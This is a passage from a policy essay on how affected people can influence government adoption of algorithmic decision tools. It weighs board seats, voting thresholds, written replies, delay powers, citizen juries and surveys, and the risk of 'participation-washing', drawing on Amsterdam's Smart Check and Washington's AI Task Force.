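Three members of a nine-seat board have slightly more influence than five members of a 15-seat board when their colleagues are sceptical. Washington's law sets the number of seats rather than their share of the total, so a legislature can weaken the three seats by creating a larger body. On a body the size of the AI Task Force, three sceptics of a popular tool would almost never change the result. A rule reserving a third of the seats would be harder to dilute.

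A bloc is also harder to form than the calculation assumes. If 60% of defendants oppose a tool and a court picks three of them at random, all three will agree only 28% of the time, assuming they vote independently. A board that follows Mansbridge's advice and chooses representatives who disagree with one another will have a bloc even less often. The board gains a wider range of knowledge, but the representatives lose some voting strength. That is worthwhile if they are there mainly for what they know.

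The larger omission is persuasion. Suppose the three members argue well enough to raise each colleague's chance of agreeing from 20% to 40%. If they had votes, their side would then win 56% of the time, up from 7%. If they only advised the other twelve, who needed seven votes to decide, their side would win 16% of the time, up from 0.4%. Persuasion alone would therefore help them more than votes alone (16% against 7%), though having both would help far more. An advisory member can still matter a great deal without a vote, provided she is present when the others make up their minds.

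The calculation also takes the board's agenda as given. The federal sentencing commissioners never voted on the main changes their Sentence Impact Advisory Group asked for, so giving the group votes on the seven amendments the commissioners adopted would not have helped it much. A right to put one proposal a year to a vote could be more useful than another seat, especially if the proposal can be to stop using the tool.

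Changing the threshold has a stronger effect than adding seats. If the 15-member board needed twelve votes to approve a tool, three opponents would change the outcome 73% of the time, even if each of the other members had only a 20% chance of voting against it. But any other three members would have the same power, including three who disliked the tool because it released too many people. Blocking a tool also leaves the old way of deciding in place, which in Amsterdam meant decisions by caseworkers who had biases of their own. A high threshold makes sense for a tool that could do severe and lasting harm, but less so for one that would modestly improve a bad system.

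### Replies, delays, juries and surveys

People can also influence a decision without sitting on the body that makes it. The simplest arrangement is a separate panel of people with lived experience whose advice the decision-maker must answer in writing. Its members are not outnumbered, and they can work out a position together before officials hear it. But they are absent when the officials deliberate, so they can't correct a misunderstanding or respond to a new idea.

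The duty to answer is worth little unless it is specific. Amsterdam's executive had to consider the Participation Council's advice explicitly, but it still went ahead with the pilot. A better rule would require an agency to reply to each recommendation, with its evidence, before it signs a contract or starts a trial. If the panel objects that a tool treats missed buses as flight, the agency would have to show how often that happens or admit it doesn't know. A judge, journalist or legislator could then use the answer, even if the panel had no further power.

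A power to delay goes further and still leaves the final decision with officials. Suppose a good bail tool would prevent ten needless detentions a month and a faulty one would add ten. The panel can insist on a three-month test in which the tool scores real cases but no judge sees the scores. If the tool is good, 30 people are needlessly detained during the delay. If it is faulty and the court would otherwise use it for three years, the delay prevents 360 needless detentions.

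On those figures, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds about 8%. The calculation assumes that the test would find the fault and that nobody else would notice it for three years. If the test is less reliable, the chance of a fault has to be higher to justify the delay. A panel that could delay a tool repeatedly would have something close to a veto, so each delay should have a fixed length and a stated purpose. With those limits, the power to delay is the most promising of these powers for a case like Amsterdam's, where the important bias appeared only when the city tried the model on new applicants.

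Another option is a panel drawn by lot, whose members would mostly have no first-hand experience. They would hear from people who did, including defendants, victims and court staff, much as a jury hears witnesses. This addresses the worry about people judging their own cause. However, whoever picks the witnesses can shape the outcome, and witnesses who leave after testifying can't catch later mistakes. Groups of affected people should therefore choose some of the witnesses, who should come back to comment on the draft conclusions. Drawing members by lot may not win public trust by itself, since Facebook users in the experiment by Pan and colleagues rated a jury as less legitimate than an expert panel.

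Surveys are better than a few seats at measuring what claimants think overall. If 60% of claimants oppose a tool and the rest favour it, three claimants picked at random will have a majority in favour about 35% of the time. A random survey of 400 claimants would almost never get the direction wrong, and would estimate the share to within about five percentage points. But survey respondents can't cross-examine a vendor or ask for a document. The questions also reflect the blind spots of whoever wrote them, as they did in the welfare surveys.

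These arrangements work better together than as alternatives. Lived-experience members can write the survey questions and bring the results to the meeting, where they can then speak for more people than themselves.

### When participation becomes cover

An agency can set up any of these arrangements and use it mainly as evidence of its own good faith. The best-known version of this criticism is in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), in which Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation-washing". They noted that machine learning already depends on a lot of participation, much of it from people who label data or train systems by using them, often for little or no pay. They distinguished this participation as work from consultation, in which designers ask for views when they choose, and from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships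 and a real share of power. They criticized developers for treating participation as a procedure they can add to any project to make it fair.

Later research supports the worry. Lenhart cites a 2023 assessment by Corbett and colleagues, who found that many participatory AI projects struggle to give meaningful influence to the people subject to algorithmic decisions. Lenhart accepts that a federal programme could also end up involving people only for show.

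An agency can reject advice in good faith, because advisers can be wrong and accepting everything they proposed would give them a veto. What the agency concedes over time is better evidence of its intentions. If a panel makes 30 recommendations in three years and the agency accepts only those that change the wording of a leaflet, outsiders have reason to doubt its good faith. They can see that pattern only if the agency publishes the recommendations and its replies.

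Some rules make it harder for an agency to use members as cover. The most important is that members join before the decision to buy and can recommend buying nothing. An organisation outside the agency should choose at least some of them, so that officials can't fill the seats with people too grateful for the invitation to object. Members should be paid, which addresses the complaint about unpaid work, and should have access to the documents they need to give informed advice. They also need the right to publish a dissent in their own words, next to the agency's announcement. Otherwise, a county could announce that it developed a bail tool "with people who have been through the system" without disclosing that a former defendant among them voted against it.

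These rules would have little effect if the agency could close the panel when it became inconvenient. Amsterdam's executive proposed abolishing its Participation Council less than two years after the council's advice on Smart Check, and members of the next panel may remember that even if the proposal was unrelated to the advice. A legislature can fix a panel's term and budget in advance and require a public vote to close it early.

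Such rules also make a panel less attractive to the agency it oversees. A county that would gladly hold three listening sessions may refuse to create a body that can delay its contracts and publish objections to them. If participation is voluntary, the agencies that accept strong rules will tend to be those already willing to listen. Legislatures therefore have a reason to require the seats, as Washington did, and to extend the requirement to the permanent bodies that Washington left out.
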